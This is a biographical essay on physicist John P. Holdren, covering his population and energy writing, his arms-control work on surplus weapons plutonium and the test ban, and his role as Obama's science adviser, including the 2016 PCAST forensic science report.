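# John P. Holdren: from energy and arms-control scholar to Obama's science adviser

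## Training in plasma physics and the turn to energy and environment

John P. Holdren, born in Sewickley, Pennsylvania, in 1944, is an American physicist who has spent most of his career on energy, the environment and nuclear arms control. He was President Barack Obama's science adviser from January 2009 to January 2017, and has held that post longer than anyone else, according to his Harvard Kennedy School biography. For nearly all of that time he also directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. He also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts that writes reports for the president. He had led several of the panel's fusion and energy studies under Bill Clinton.

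### From plasmas to energy policy

Holdren began as an aerospace engineer. He took two degrees in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 1965 and 1966. The Belfer Center's *CV of John P Holdren* (2026) records that as a senior he co-chaired a student project to design a crewed mission to Mars. Around the same time he worked for Lockheed on the physics of re-entry, the return of fast-moving vehicles through the atmosphere, but his theses were about plasmas.

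A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their atoms. It conducts electricity, and magnetic fields can move it. Fusion researchers hope to use such fields to hold a very hot plasma in place long enough for light atomic nuclei to merge and release energy.

Holdren's master's thesis dealt with Landau damping in a uniform magnetic field. In Landau damping, a wave passing through a plasma dies away even though the particles rarely collide. Particles moving slightly slower than the wave take energy from it, and those moving slightly faster give energy back. There are usually more of the slower ones, so the wave fades. For his Stanford doctorate, which he finished in 1970 under the plasma physicist Oscar Buneman, he studied the stability of a flat slab of confined plasma whose properties vary from place to place, again ignoring collisions. If a plasma is unstable, a small disturbance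 grows instead of shrinking, and the hot gas may escape confinement.

In July 1970 Holdren joined the theory group of the magnetic fusion division at Livermore, the federal weapons and energy laboratory in California. In Scientific American's *Exit Interview* (2017) he recalled that when he began, in 1966, people expected fusion power by 1980. In 1980 they expected it by 2000, and in 2000 by 2035. At the end of 2016 he thought fusion would not generate a kilowatt-hour before 2050. He still wanted more money for it, partly because the performance of fusion devices had for most of that period improved faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, and partly because the world has so few energy sources that are practically inexhaustible.

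Holdren left full-time fusion work early in his career. In January 1972 he went on leave to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he split his time between the humanities and social sciences division and the Environmental Quality Laboratory. In July 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, hired him as an assistant professor of energy and resources, and that year he co-founded the Energy and Resources Group, a graduate programme open to the whole campus. He stayed involved in physics as an adviser to Livermore until 1994.

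The Group had an unusual structure for a university. Holdren told senators in a 2009 biographical statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Executive Office of the President* (2010), that it had a handful of its own faculty, 50 to 100 affiliated professors paid by other departments, 50 to 60 graduate students, and the power to grant its own degrees. A programme in energy and resources had to combine what a physics department teaches about how a coal plant turns heat into electricity with what an economics department teaches about how that electricity is priced. It also had to cover the damage from the smoke and who should bear it.

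In a 1978 article on coal, Holdren wrote that the cheapest energy sources are often the dirtiest or the riskiest politically, while people want energy that is convenient, clean, secure and "dirt cheap" all at once. He thought the United States depended on coal so heavily that it had to make it clean enough to live with, rather than give it up. Thermodynamics or price theory alone would not have led him to that conclusion.

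### Population, affluence and technology

Holdren began turning to energy and environment before he worked at Livermore. As a doctoral student he started writing with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist famous for predicting mass starvation in *The Population Bomb*. Their first joint paper, written in late 1968, argued that technological fixes alone could not cope with population growth and rising consumption per person. The paper that had a lasting influence appeared in *Science* in March 1971.

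Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), in *Impact of Population Growth*, set out to rebut the idea that the size and growth of the US population contributed only a little to environmental damage. They began with a very simple relation:

I = P × F

In the equation I = P × F, I is a society's total negative impact on the environment, P is its population, and F is the impact per person. If F is constant, doubling the population doubles the damage. But Holdren and Paul Ehrlich thought F depends on P, so they rewrote the equation as I = P × F(P). The first part of their paper is about why F might rise with P. A growing population uses up the richest ores first and must then dig deeper and haul farther, which takes more energy per person. There are also thresholds beyond which natural systems fail, so a lake that can break down the sewage of 500 people may be unable to handle that of 505.

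Their sewage example shows the mechanism best. If a river can absorb only a fixed amount of waste and the population doubles, each person's discharge must fall by half. Cleaning water more thoroughly costs disproportionately more. Basic treatment in a large plant cost about 8 cents per thousand gallons, and advanced treatment cost two to four times as much. If halving the discharge doubles the cost per person, the total cost quadruples, because twice as many people each pay twice as much.

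In the paper, Ehrlich and Holdren also responded to the demographer Ansley Coale, who had played down the role of population by pointing out that electricity use per person had multiplied since 1940. They argued that electricity was the wrong measure because Americans had been switching to it from other forms of energy. Electricity use rose 760 percent between 1940 and 1969, but total energy use rose only 140 percent, while the population rose 53 percent.

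If energy use and population are both set at 100 in 1940, energy use reaches 240 by 1969 and population reaches 153. Had each American continued to use the 1940 amount, energy use would have risen by 53 points, or 38 percent of the actual 140-point increase, which is the share the two authors credited to population growth. Use per person rose by about 57 percent, which would have added 57 points if the population had not grown. The remaining 30 points come from the additional people each using the additional amount, and they cannot be assigned to either cause by arithmetic alone. Attributing them all to population growth raises its share to 59 percent.

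The better-known formula came out of a quarrel with Barry Commoner, a biologist and probably the most prominent environmentalist of the day. Since late 1969, Commoner had been telling audiences that faulty technology accounted for 95 percent of the problem. He blamed the products and processes that American industry had adopted after the Second World War, and thought population and rising wealth were minor causes. His own equation set pollution equal to population times production per person times pollution per unit of production.

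Ehrlich and Holdren took that equation over and renamed its parts in a critique of Commoner's book *The Closing Circle*, which they circulated in late 1971 and published in 1972:

I = P × A × T

A stands for affluence, meaning production or consumption per person, and T for technology, meaning the impact of each unit produced. They replied that the factors multiply, so a bad technology does more harm in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one. Suppose a new process doubles the pollution from each unit of output. In a country with twice the people and twice the output per person, the additional pollution is four times as great. Population and affluence therefore matter even when neither is growing. The three factors also influence one another, which makes it even harder to assign each a percentage of the blame. In *A brief history of “IPAT”* (2018), which he wrote in 1993 and first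 circulated privately, Holdren gives his side of the dispute with some heat and accuses Commoner of selective data and bad arithmetic.

Holdren and Ehrlich had the stronger logical argument, since a figure like 95 percent means little when the causes multiply. But the formula I = P × A × T cannot show that population is a *large* cause either. It is true by definition, because affluence and technology are defined so that the product comes out right. Holdren mocked Commoner's version as an achievement on a par with noticing that national product equals population times product per head, and the same criticism applies to his own formula. The earlier claim that impact per person rises as population grows had real content, but the 1971 paper supported it with good examples and no measured curve. Some critics on the left rejected both sides. Science for the People's *Ecology for the People* accused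 both Ehrlich and Commoner of leaving out radical social analysis.

Holdren was still using the formula in 2009, with more emphasis on technology (T). When a senator asked him in writing whether economic growth must damage the environment, he replied that it must only if technology stands still. To hold impact steady, T has to improve at least as fast as the economy grows. He noted that the energy needed for a dollar of US output had halved between 1970 and 2005. That is a decline of about 2 percent a year, so energy use still rose whenever the economy grew faster than that.

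His early views on population were blunter than the formula. In *Population and the American Predicament* (Holdren, 1973), he judged that the United States, with roughly 210 million people, was already more than big enough to get most of the benefits of a large population, and he urged a "decline in fertility to well below replacement". He thought 280 million in 2040 would probably be too many. When senators later read this back to him, the country had 304 million people, and he told them he no longer found it useful to look for an ideal number.

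### The wager with Julian Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, bet Ehrlich that a basket of any five non-renewable commodities Ehrlich picked would be cheaper in ten years. Ehrlich consulted Holdren and other experts, then chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the price of every metal in the basket had fallen. The conservative blog Power Line's *Ehrlich’s revenge* (2009) reproduced a George Will column that used the bet against Holdren shortly before he took office.

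The criticism was fair. The 1971 paper had argued that a growing population would have to turn to poorer ores at rising cost. If that effect had been strong in the 1980s, at least some of the five metals should have become more expensive. Simon's side better understood how substitution, new mines and weak demand push prices down.

Still, the bet covered only five metals and one decade, and a different starting year might have given a different result. It also left out environmental damage, which Holdren had mostly been writing about. The price of copper does not include the damage from a smelter's air pollution, so copper can get cheaper while environmental impact, the I in the formula, goes up.

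### "Ecoscience" and the billion deaths

Two other parts of Holdren's past have drawn more persistent attention than the wager. The first is *Ecoscience: Population, Resources, Environment*, a 1,051-page textbook he wrote with Paul and Anne Ehrlich and published in 1977. It surveys ways of slowing population growth, including coercive ones. In July 2009, four months after the Senate confirmed Holdren, the *Washington Times* reported that he had "toyed with extreme measures of population control" and had suggested how to make it more acceptable for a government to sterilise people through their drinking water.

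The newspaper was following an anonymous blog, zombietime, which said in its headline that Holdren had called forced abortions and mass sterilisation necessary to save the planet. ScienceBlogs' *Description misrepresented as endorsement* (2009) defended him by going back to the extracts. One, from page 837, concerns compulsory abortion and the US Constitution, and contains the phrase "it has been concluded". Zombietime took this as Holdren's own finding that such laws would be constitutional. Even on that reading, the headline does not follow, because a law can be constitutional without being necessary.

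The Ehrlichs answered that anyone who wanted to know what they and Holdren believed should read their many later publications, not an old encyclopaedic textbook in which "description can be misrepresented as endorsement". Before the story broke, Holdren had written in answers for his February 2009 confirmation hearing, "I have never supported government-funded sterilization," and had said that he opposed government-enforced population cuts and the harsh measures behind China's one-child policy. When asked at the hearing whether it was government's job to determine the best population size, he said no.

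His defenders have the stronger case on coercion, though "it has been concluded" was a poor way to write about forced abortion, since it leaves unclear who reached that conclusion and whether the authors agreed. Critics could fairly have said that Holdren in the 1970s wanted far fewer births and treated population control as a necessity, and that he repeatedly put his name to these views.

The second item is a sentence about famine from Paul Ehrlich's 1986 book *The Machinery of Nature*. The free-market energy blog MasterResource quotes it with a page number. Ehrlich reported Holdren as having said it was "possible" that famines caused by carbon dioxide's effect on climate "could kill as many as a billion people before the year 2020". This best-known version is Ehrlich's paraphrase, but Holdren never disowned it, and he told the Senate that he believed he had written something of the kind.

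The American Institute of Physics report *Senate Confirms Holdren as new OSTP Director* (2009) described a smooth hearing with one exception, when Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, pressed Holdren on his earlier statement about a billion deaths from global warming. In his first written question, Vitter wrote that Holdren had predicted warming "would" cause a billion deaths. At the hearing he said "could", and in a later written question he wrote that Holdren believed a billion people "will" die. Holdren gave much the same answer each time. He said that he had described a possibility, that he thought it unlikely, and that it would happen only if the climate crossed a tipping point that wrecked world food production. When Vitter asked whether it could still happen by 2020, eleven years away, Holdren said, "It could happen."

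2020 passed without anything like it, but opponents still bring the sentence up. *John 'Halloween' Holdren Remembered* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, led with it this October. Strictly speaking, it is wrong to call the sentence a failed prediction, because Holdren said only that the deaths were "possible". But that defence has a weakness, because he gave a death toll and a date without a probability. Listeners will remember the billion deaths and forget the "possible", and nobody can score such a forecast afterwards.

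Another line that Vitter read out is harder to excuse. In a 1971 article, Holdren and Ehrlich wrote that some form of ecological catastrophe, if not nuclear war, "seems almost certain to overtake us before the end of the century". Holdren told the senator that at 26 he had at least had the good sense to hedge by saying "almost certain", but those words still expressed near certainty. His more serious answer was that people issue warnings to change what happens, and that much did change: the world's rate of population growth fell by almost half after 1971, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and a string of other laws. This argument has some merit, and he also admitted to luck, above all in getting through the Cold War. But anyone who argues this way can claim credit whether or not the disaster arrives, unless they said beforehand which measures would be enough to prevent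 it.

Holdren did better when he could check his claims against measurements. In 2006 he said sea level could rise 13 feet by 2100, based on studies of how fast ice sheets broke up in earlier warm periods. By the time of the hearing, newer studies had put the upper limit at one to two metres (about 3.3 to 6.5 feet), and he told Vitter that he no longer used the old figure.

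## Nuclear arms control and the work of expert committees

Officials could easily ignore Holdren's population papers, which he wrote for other scientists and the public. From the early 1980s he also worked in groups that had access to government officials. He met Soviet scientists privately through the Pugwash Conferences, chaired arms-control studies at the National Academy of Sciences, and led panels that reported to President Clinton.

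### Pugwash and the Nobel lecture

The Pugwash Conferences, an international organisation of scientists and public figures, work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons and war. They began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto against nuclear war. Participants attend as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and talk in private. During the Cold War, a Soviet physicist could try out a proposal on American weapons experts without committing the Soviet government to it. Participants from each side could then tell officials at home what the other might accept.

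In its 1995 *Award ceremony speech*, the Nobel committee said Pugwash had "probably" played a real part in the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and two agreements of 1972. The qualification is needed because private advice leaves few traces and the governments had their own reasons to sign.

According to his Belfer Center CV, Holdren joined the Pugwash council and its executive committee in 1982 and chaired the committee from 1987 to 1997. The committee steers the organisation between council meetings, so he helped run Pugwash through the last years of the Soviet Union and the confusion that followed. He also edited books with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had signed the 1955 manifesto and become the central figure in Pugwash. The books covered subjects including missile defence and the conversion of military research to civilian use.

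Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and Holdren gave the organisation's lecture in Oslo that December. In the shortened text, *Arms limitation and peace building in the post-cold-war world* (1996), he began by denying credit to both hawks and doves. He thought both underestimated how much luck had kept the superpowers from nuclear war. He then described six remaining dangers:

- the accidental or panicked use of weapons still deployed
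- a stall in arms reductions
- the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons
- the leftover stocks of weapons and their ingredients
- local wars
- poverty and environmental decline

Holdren proposed "zero alert" for the deployed weapons. Nuclear states would make it physically impossible to launch them for hours or days, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. He argued that deterrence does not require an instant reply, provided the weapons can survive an attack, and that giving it up would almost eliminate the risk of accidental nuclear war. On proliferation, he said a few states could not expect to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely while telling everyone else to do without them. He wanted a complete test ban soon and, eventually, a world without nuclear weapons.

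The United States and Russia never adopted zero alert. Holdren also warned that abandoning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, would doom START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, and every attempt at deeper cuts. He was right about START II, which Russia renounced in June 2002, the day after the United States left the missile-defence treaty. But he was too pessimistic about deeper cuts, because the two countries agreed to further reductions in 2010.

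For the last danger, he returned to population, consumption and technology. He cited two earlier estimates that lasting prosperity for everyone would take 10 to 20 percent of rich countries' national product for several decades. He thought the figures were still about right but admitted that no government had seriously considered them, and this part of the lecture reads more like a statement of need than a proposal.

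### Fifty tonnes of plutonium

Within arms control, Holdren knew most about the material left over from nuclear weapons. From 1993 to 2005 he chaired the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, though one Harvard biography gives his starting year as 1994. Most Academy committees disband after one study, but this one has existed since 1980, and part of its job is to talk with scientists abroad.

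The plutonium work came out of those talks. In March 1992 the committee met a group from the Russian Academy of Sciences. After members briefed Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, he asked them for a full study, which the National Academy of Sciences published as *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994). Wolfgang Panofsky, the committee's previous chair, led the study, and its staff director, Matthew Bunn, drafted much of the report. Holdren chaired the parent committee and a separate panel on reactors, which published its own volume in 1995.

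The United States and Russia were each dismantling up to about 2,000 warheads a year and expected to have at least 50 tonnes of surplus plutonium. Fifty tonnes would be enough for 12,500 bombs at the committee's planning figure of 4 kilograms per weapon.

Highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, was easier to deal with. Plant operators can blend it with a more common form of uranium to make reactor fuel, and few countries have the enrichment technology to reverse the process. Blending does not work for plutonium because nearly any mixture of its isotopes can explode, and separating it from other elements takes only chemistry.

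The committee recommended the "spent-fuel standard", under which governments would make the surplus plutonium roughly as hard to recover for weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from commercial reactors. That fuel stays so radioactive for decades that a thief would find it very hard to steal or process.

The National Academy of Sciences committee decided how hard weapons plutonium should be to use by comparing it with the civilian stock, which was several times larger than the military one and growing by 60 to 70 tonnes a year. If weapons plutonium remained easier to use than civilian plutonium, governments would have to guard it specially forever. If they made it much harder to use, a bomb-maker could turn to the civilian material, so the extra spending would add little safety unless governments treated that material too.

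This is a good argument about where to spend money first, but it has two weaknesses as a description of safety. The radiation fades over the decades, as the committee acknowledged, and a state with its own reprocessing plant can recover plutonium from spent fuel at any time. The standard therefore protects better against thieves than against a government that later decides to recover the plutonium.

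In its 1995 report for the National Academy of Sciences, Holdren's panel also argued against storing the two countries' plutonium indefinitely, even under guard. The panel said this would prolong the risk of theft and suggest to other countries that the disarmament was reversible. It acknowledged that storage was cheap, since the American site needed heavy security anyway.

### Fuel, glass or a deep hole

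The committee considered two disposal routes the most promising. One was to mix plutonium and uranium oxides into mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, and burn it once in an existing reactor, without reprocessing the used fuel. Reactors in several countries already did this. The committee thought the work could start in about ten years and finish 20 to 40 years later. A single reactor designed to run entirely on MOX could use 50 tonnes of plutonium in 30 years. But the United States had no working plant to make the fuel, licensing would be contentious, and the subsidy might range from a few hundred million dollars to a few billion.

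The alternative was vitrification, which meant mixing the plutonium with highly radioactive waste and molten glass and casting the mixture into large logs. It was easier to guard than fuel-making and probably easier to license in the United States, though it had more unsolved technical problems. Russian officials disliked vitrification because they regarded plutonium as valuable and wanted the electricity it could generate.

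Deep boreholes might prove as good. They would put plutonium far beyond a thief's reach, but the state that controlled the site could still dig it up. Nobody knew how long licensing would take. The committee rejected launching the plutonium into space or diluting it in the ocean. Destroying nearly all of it in reactors could cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and take many decades or centuries.

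Holdren and his colleagues saw the programme as a security expense, like the money the two countries had spent making the plutonium, so neither cost nor electricity was meant to decide the matter. The surplus could fuel the world's reactors for only a few months, and MOX cost more than ordinary fuel even if the plutonium was free.

### From the Academy to the two presidents

Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint scientific commission when he met Clinton at Hyde Park in October 1995, according to the American Physical Society. Holdren co-chaired it with the Russian physicist Evgeny Velikhov, and each country supplied five members. All five Americans had worked on the Academy studies, and Bunn was the American secretary. This overlap probably explains how the spent-fuel standard passed from the Academy to the commission.

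In its *Final Report* (1997), the US-Russian Independent Scientific Commission on Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium urged both governments to develop MOX and vitrification together. It recommended starting with existing reactors, because new ones would take too long, and called for a formal agreement. Money was the largest obstacle. The American Institute of Physics' *Independent Scientific Panel Advocates Dual Strategy for Plutonium Disposal* (1997) reported the commission's estimate that processing and fuel plants would cost around a billion dollars, which Russia could not pay alone. The commission suggested borrowing against Russia's future uranium sales.

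The US Energy Department had announced the same two-track policy in December 1996, after the commission gave both governments an interim report but before it issued the final one. The commission was one of several influences, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) says the US government heeded the Academy. The government declared about 50 tonnes of plutonium surplus and in 2000 signed an agreement with Russia under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes. American officials said the combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 weapons, which works out to 4 kilograms each.

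### What became of the programme

The commission had wanted two methods so that trouble with one would not stop the work. The George W. Bush administration cancelled the glass programme in 2002, leaving the United States dependent on a MOX plant in South Carolina. That plant proved too expensive, as CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* recounts, and the Obama administration turned to "dilute and dispose", in which workers mix the plutonium with other material and bury it in a New Mexico repository. This method is simpler, but it does not surround the plutonium with the intense radiation that protects spent fuel.

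Russia had wanted both countries to use the plutonium in reactors, S&P Global notes, and Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, while Holdren was in the White House. Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from it on 27 October 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Specialists disagree about whether the agreement was ever in force. Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) dates its start to 2011. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, says it never took effect because Russia did not officially publish its ratification law. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) adds that Putin's 2016 decree barred military use of the Russian material and that the new law does not revoke this decree.

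The American programme sent its first diluted plutonium to the repository in 2022, twenty-eight years after the Academy study. The government formally chose the method over MOX in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2024). Thirteen months later President Trump ordered a halt, except where the government had legal obligations to South Carolina, and told the Energy Department to offer plutonium to industry as fuel.

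The offer covers 19.7 tonnes of plutonium. Clarke (2026), in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, calls all of it weapons-grade, but IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025) puts the weapons-grade part at about 7.1 tonnes. The difference matters less than it may seem because the 1994 committee found that reactor-grade plutonium can also be used to make bombs.

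Officials described surplus plutonium as "a vital energy asset" in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026). Five companies began negotiating for it in May 2026. According to Clarke, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz warned that the policy could encourage other countries to develop technology usable in weapons. nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) describes how three environmental groups and their allies pressed the department for a public review in September.

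The new policy reverses the Academy's priorities. The Academy based its case mainly on the risks of theft and proliferation. Those risks remain even though, as the policy's supporters could fairly point out, fuel prices have changed since 1994 and some new reactors need fuel that is hard to buy. The government also has not chosen a disposal method and kept to it, which is what Holdren's commission most wanted.

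### The test-ban study

Holdren had called in Oslo for a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States signed a treaty banning them in 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because of technical doubts about whether other countries could test secretly and whether American warheads would remain reliable without tests. An eleven-member Academy committee under Holdren studied both questions at the request of John Shalikashvili, a retired general who had reviewed the treaty for the government, and reported in July 2002.

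The committee concluded that monitors could reliably detect and identify underground explosions in hard rock down to about 0.1 kilotons across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. A cheater might muffle a larger blast by setting it off in a big cavity, but could not count on hiding anything above 1 or 2 kilotons. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the committee also found that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests, but would have to inspect components closely and keep good scientists. Three former directors of the weapons laboratories sat on the committee, so critics could not easily dismiss it as a group of disarmament campaigners.

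Some small tests could therefore escape notice, but the committee judged that anything a country could achieve by cheating under the treaty would be less dangerous than unrestricted testing, which could give many more adversaries sophisticated weapons. This comparison plainly favours the treaty, but Holdren (2002) said in *Technical Issues Related to Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the committee took no position on whether the Senate should ratify it, because that also depended on military and political questions.

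A later Academy committee confirmed the main findings on monitoring and the stockpile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The United States has still not ratified the treaty. Better evidence removed some objections but did not produce the two-thirds majority needed for ratification.

### Clinton's panels and the price of energy research

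As a member of Clinton's PCAST from 1994 to 2001, Holdren led panels on the security of nuclear materials, fusion, energy research and international energy cooperation. The nuclear panel worked in 1994 and 1995, when American officials feared thefts from poorly guarded Russian sites. US spending on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials rose from a few million dollars to about $85 million within two years. The panel was not solely responsible for this increase, since the weapons laboratories were already working directly with their Russian counterparts.

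In its 1997 study, Holdren's energy panel called for raising the Energy Department's annual budget for applied energy research from about $1.3 billion in fiscal 1997 to $2.4 billion in 2003. Nearly four-fifths of the increase would go to energy efficiency and renewable sources. The panel argued that private companies would not spend enough on research whose benefits, such as cleaner air or less dependence on imported oil, went mostly to other people.

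Congress increased some of the budgets but kept spending well below the levels the panel had recommended. For example, the panel had proposed a competitive programme of research on nuclear fission, starting at $50 million a year. Holdren persuaded the government to try the idea, and Congress created the programme in fiscal 1999 with $19 million.

### Harvard, Woods Hole and the AAAS

Holdren moved from Berkeley to Harvard in 1996 and directed the Kennedy School's programme on science, technology and public policy until the end of 2008. He continued the plutonium work there with Bunn, and in 2002 and 2003 they published reports with Anthony Wier on securing nuclear weapons and materials.

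He also kept looking for an energy policy that could get through Congress. From 2002 he co-chaired the National Commission on Energy Policy, an independent group whose members came from both parties and several industries. His fellow chairs were William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush, and John Rowe, the head of the power company Exelon. In December 2004 the commission proposed a national market in greenhouse-gas permits. The government would sell extra permits at a fixed price, initially $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, so companies would know the most they would have to pay.

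The price cap made the plan easier for industry to accept, but it also let emissions exceed the target whenever cutting them cost more than $7 a ton. Senator Jeff Bingaman drew on the plan for his own climate proposals. Although an electricity executive was among the plan's sponsors, Congress never enacted a national permit market.

From June 2005 to December 2008 Holdren was also president and director of the Woods Hole Research Center in Massachusetts, now the Woodwell Climate Research Center, which studies how forests, soils and other land ecosystems affect the climate. He had been a visiting scholar there in 1992 and later vice chair of its trustees. During the same years he helped lead a scientific group that advised the United Nations on climate change. The title of its 2007 report included the phrases "avoiding the unmanageable", meaning cutting emissions, and "managing the unavoidable",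 meaning adapting to the warming that cuts could no longer prevent.

Holdren was president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scientific society that publishes *Science*, in 2006 and 2007. In his presidential address, "Science and Technology for Sustainable Well-Being", he argued that human well-being depends on economic, sociopolitical and environmental conditions, and that none can make up for the failure of another. For instance, a country's wealth cannot make up for a ruined environment if its farms and water supplies depend on that environment.

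He asked scientists to work on poverty, competition for land and water, the oceans, energy and climate, and the elimination of nuclear weapons. He had raised much of this in Oslo, but now he also asked his fellow scientists and engineers to "tithe" ten percent of their working time to improving the human condition. Many younger researchers could not have done so unless universities and laboratories changed what they reward.

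## Science adviser to President Obama, 2009 to 2017

Holdren had advised governments from outside for nearly three decades when Obama announced his nomination in December 2008. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned him on 12 February 2009, and some exchanges about his old predictions were awkward, but the full Senate confirmed him unanimously on 19 March. By then he had been working at the White House for two months, because one of his jobs did not require Senate confirmation.

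### Four posts and a borrowed staff

That job was assistant to the president for science and technology. A president can give the title to anyone or leave it vacant, and George W. Bush never gave it to his science adviser, John Marburger. Shea and Sargent (2016), in the Congressional Research Service report *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, explain that assistants usually get closer to the president than other staff do. Assistants can also advise him in confidence and decline to testify before Congress.

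The law set Holdren's duties as director of OSTP, the post that required Senate confirmation. He advised on research budgets and on the science behind policy, and Congress could require him to testify.

The other two posts came with Holdren's title of assistant to the president. As co-chair of PCAST, he could ask leading outside scientists about a problem and take their answer to the president. His CV lists 34 PCAST reports from the Obama years, the first on swine flu and the last on semiconductors. He also ran the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal departments coordinate science policy. The president formally chairs it, but presidents and cabinet secretaries rarely attend, so Holdren chaired it in practice and OSTP staff did the work with lower-ranking agency officials.

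None of this let him give orders to departments. Each year OSTP and the White House budget office wrote a joint memo on research priorities, which agencies were free to use or ignore when they drafted their budgets. OSTP did not review the drafts before the agencies submitted them. After that, it could argue for changes, but the president, the budget director and the cabinet made the final choices.

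The office was also small. In *Science in its Rightful Place*, the slides for an April 2016 talk, Holdren (2016) put its staff at about 130 and its budget at about $5.6 million a year. That was roughly $43,000 a person, far too little to pay them all, and other agencies, universities and foundations covered most of the difference. Of the 117 people whom Shea and Sargent counted that March, 56 were civil servants on loan from other agencies, 19 were fellows and 10 were on temporary assignment, mostly from institutions such as universities and research centres.

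Borrowing staff let Holdren build the largest staff in the office's history without asking Congress for much money. It also made the office easy to shrink, and by November 2017, under President Trump, it had about 45 people. Even at the office's peak, three of the four associate director posts, which need Senate confirmation, were vacant, according to Physics Today's *Holdren lauds Obama's science and technology accomplishments* (2016).

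Holdren's influence therefore depended on whether Obama backed him and whether agencies expected to benefit. One example was the BRAIN Initiative, a programme to map and record the activity of large groups of neurons. OSTP's Tom Kalil spent months recruiting the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the Pentagon's research agency, and the agencies supplied the money. The initiative cost a few hundred million dollars a year, many times OSTP's budget.

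### Forensic science, from the president's question to the courts

The Justice Department was harder to persuade. In 2015 Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do to make forensic evidence reliable. The National Research Council had reported in 2009 that examiners in several fields had never properly tested their methods, and DNA tests had freed hundreds of wrongly convicted people.

Eric Lander, the geneticist who co-chaired PCAST with Holdren, led the working group. Holdren was not on it, though he signed the letter accompanying the report to Obama. According to the White House (2016), the council spent a year on the study and reviewed more than 2,000 papers. It also consulted nine current or former federal judges.

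PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) examined methods for deciding whether two samples, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, come from the same source. Under the council's two criteria, a method has "foundational validity" if studies by more than one group show that it gives consistent results and measure how often it is wrong. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner in the case can use it reliably, did so, and does not overstate the result to the jury.

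When a method relies on an examiner's judgment, nobody can check the steps one by one. PCAST therefore wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare many pairs of samples, and researchers who know which pairs match count the mistakes. Experience and professional certificates could not replace such studies, because an examiner who never learns the true answer in real cases can make mistakes for decades without noticing.

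| Method | PCAST's finding in 2016 | False matches in the studies reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one or two people | Valid | Chance matches extremely rare; laboratory mistakes more likely |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Some software valid in limited conditions; subjective analysis not valid | No single rate |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with more errors than jurors probably expect | As many as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
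| Firearms | Not yet shown to be valid | About 1 in 66 in the only suitable study |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | Typically more than 1 in 10 |
| Shoeprints matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |

The fingerprint figures are cautious upper limits. The best estimates were 1 in 604 and 1 in 24, and the gap between them is a good reason for more studies. PCAST also looked at hair comparison. An FBI check had found that in 9 of 80 comparisons where examiners could not tell the hairs apart under a microscope, the hairs came from different people. The council urged government lawyers not to offer testimony based on methods of unknown accuracy.

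Within days, Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the existing rules on evidence rested on sound science and that her department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit, The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reported. Obama had asked for the council's advice, but it had no power to overrule his attorney general. The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked studies and, when asked, named six. Lander replied that the council had read all six and that only one tested a current method.

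Prosecutors accused the council of bias. NDAA (2016), the National District Attorneys Association's response, pointed out that PCAST wanted independent people to judge forensic methods while some of its own members had a stake in the outcome. A crime-laboratory lobby group noted that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. The concern was fair, but it did not change the error counts, which came from published or government studies that anyone could check.

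The department made a more technical case in January 2021, a week before Trump left office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors* argues that examiners compare patterns visually and do not measure them, that a method can be validated in more than one way, and that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. The Innocence Project (2021) wrote to the department's new leaders to object. The point about error rates is correct, since a good examiner with a clear print will do better than average. But it is a reason to do more testing, and it does not help a jury assess a method whose accuracy nobody has measured.

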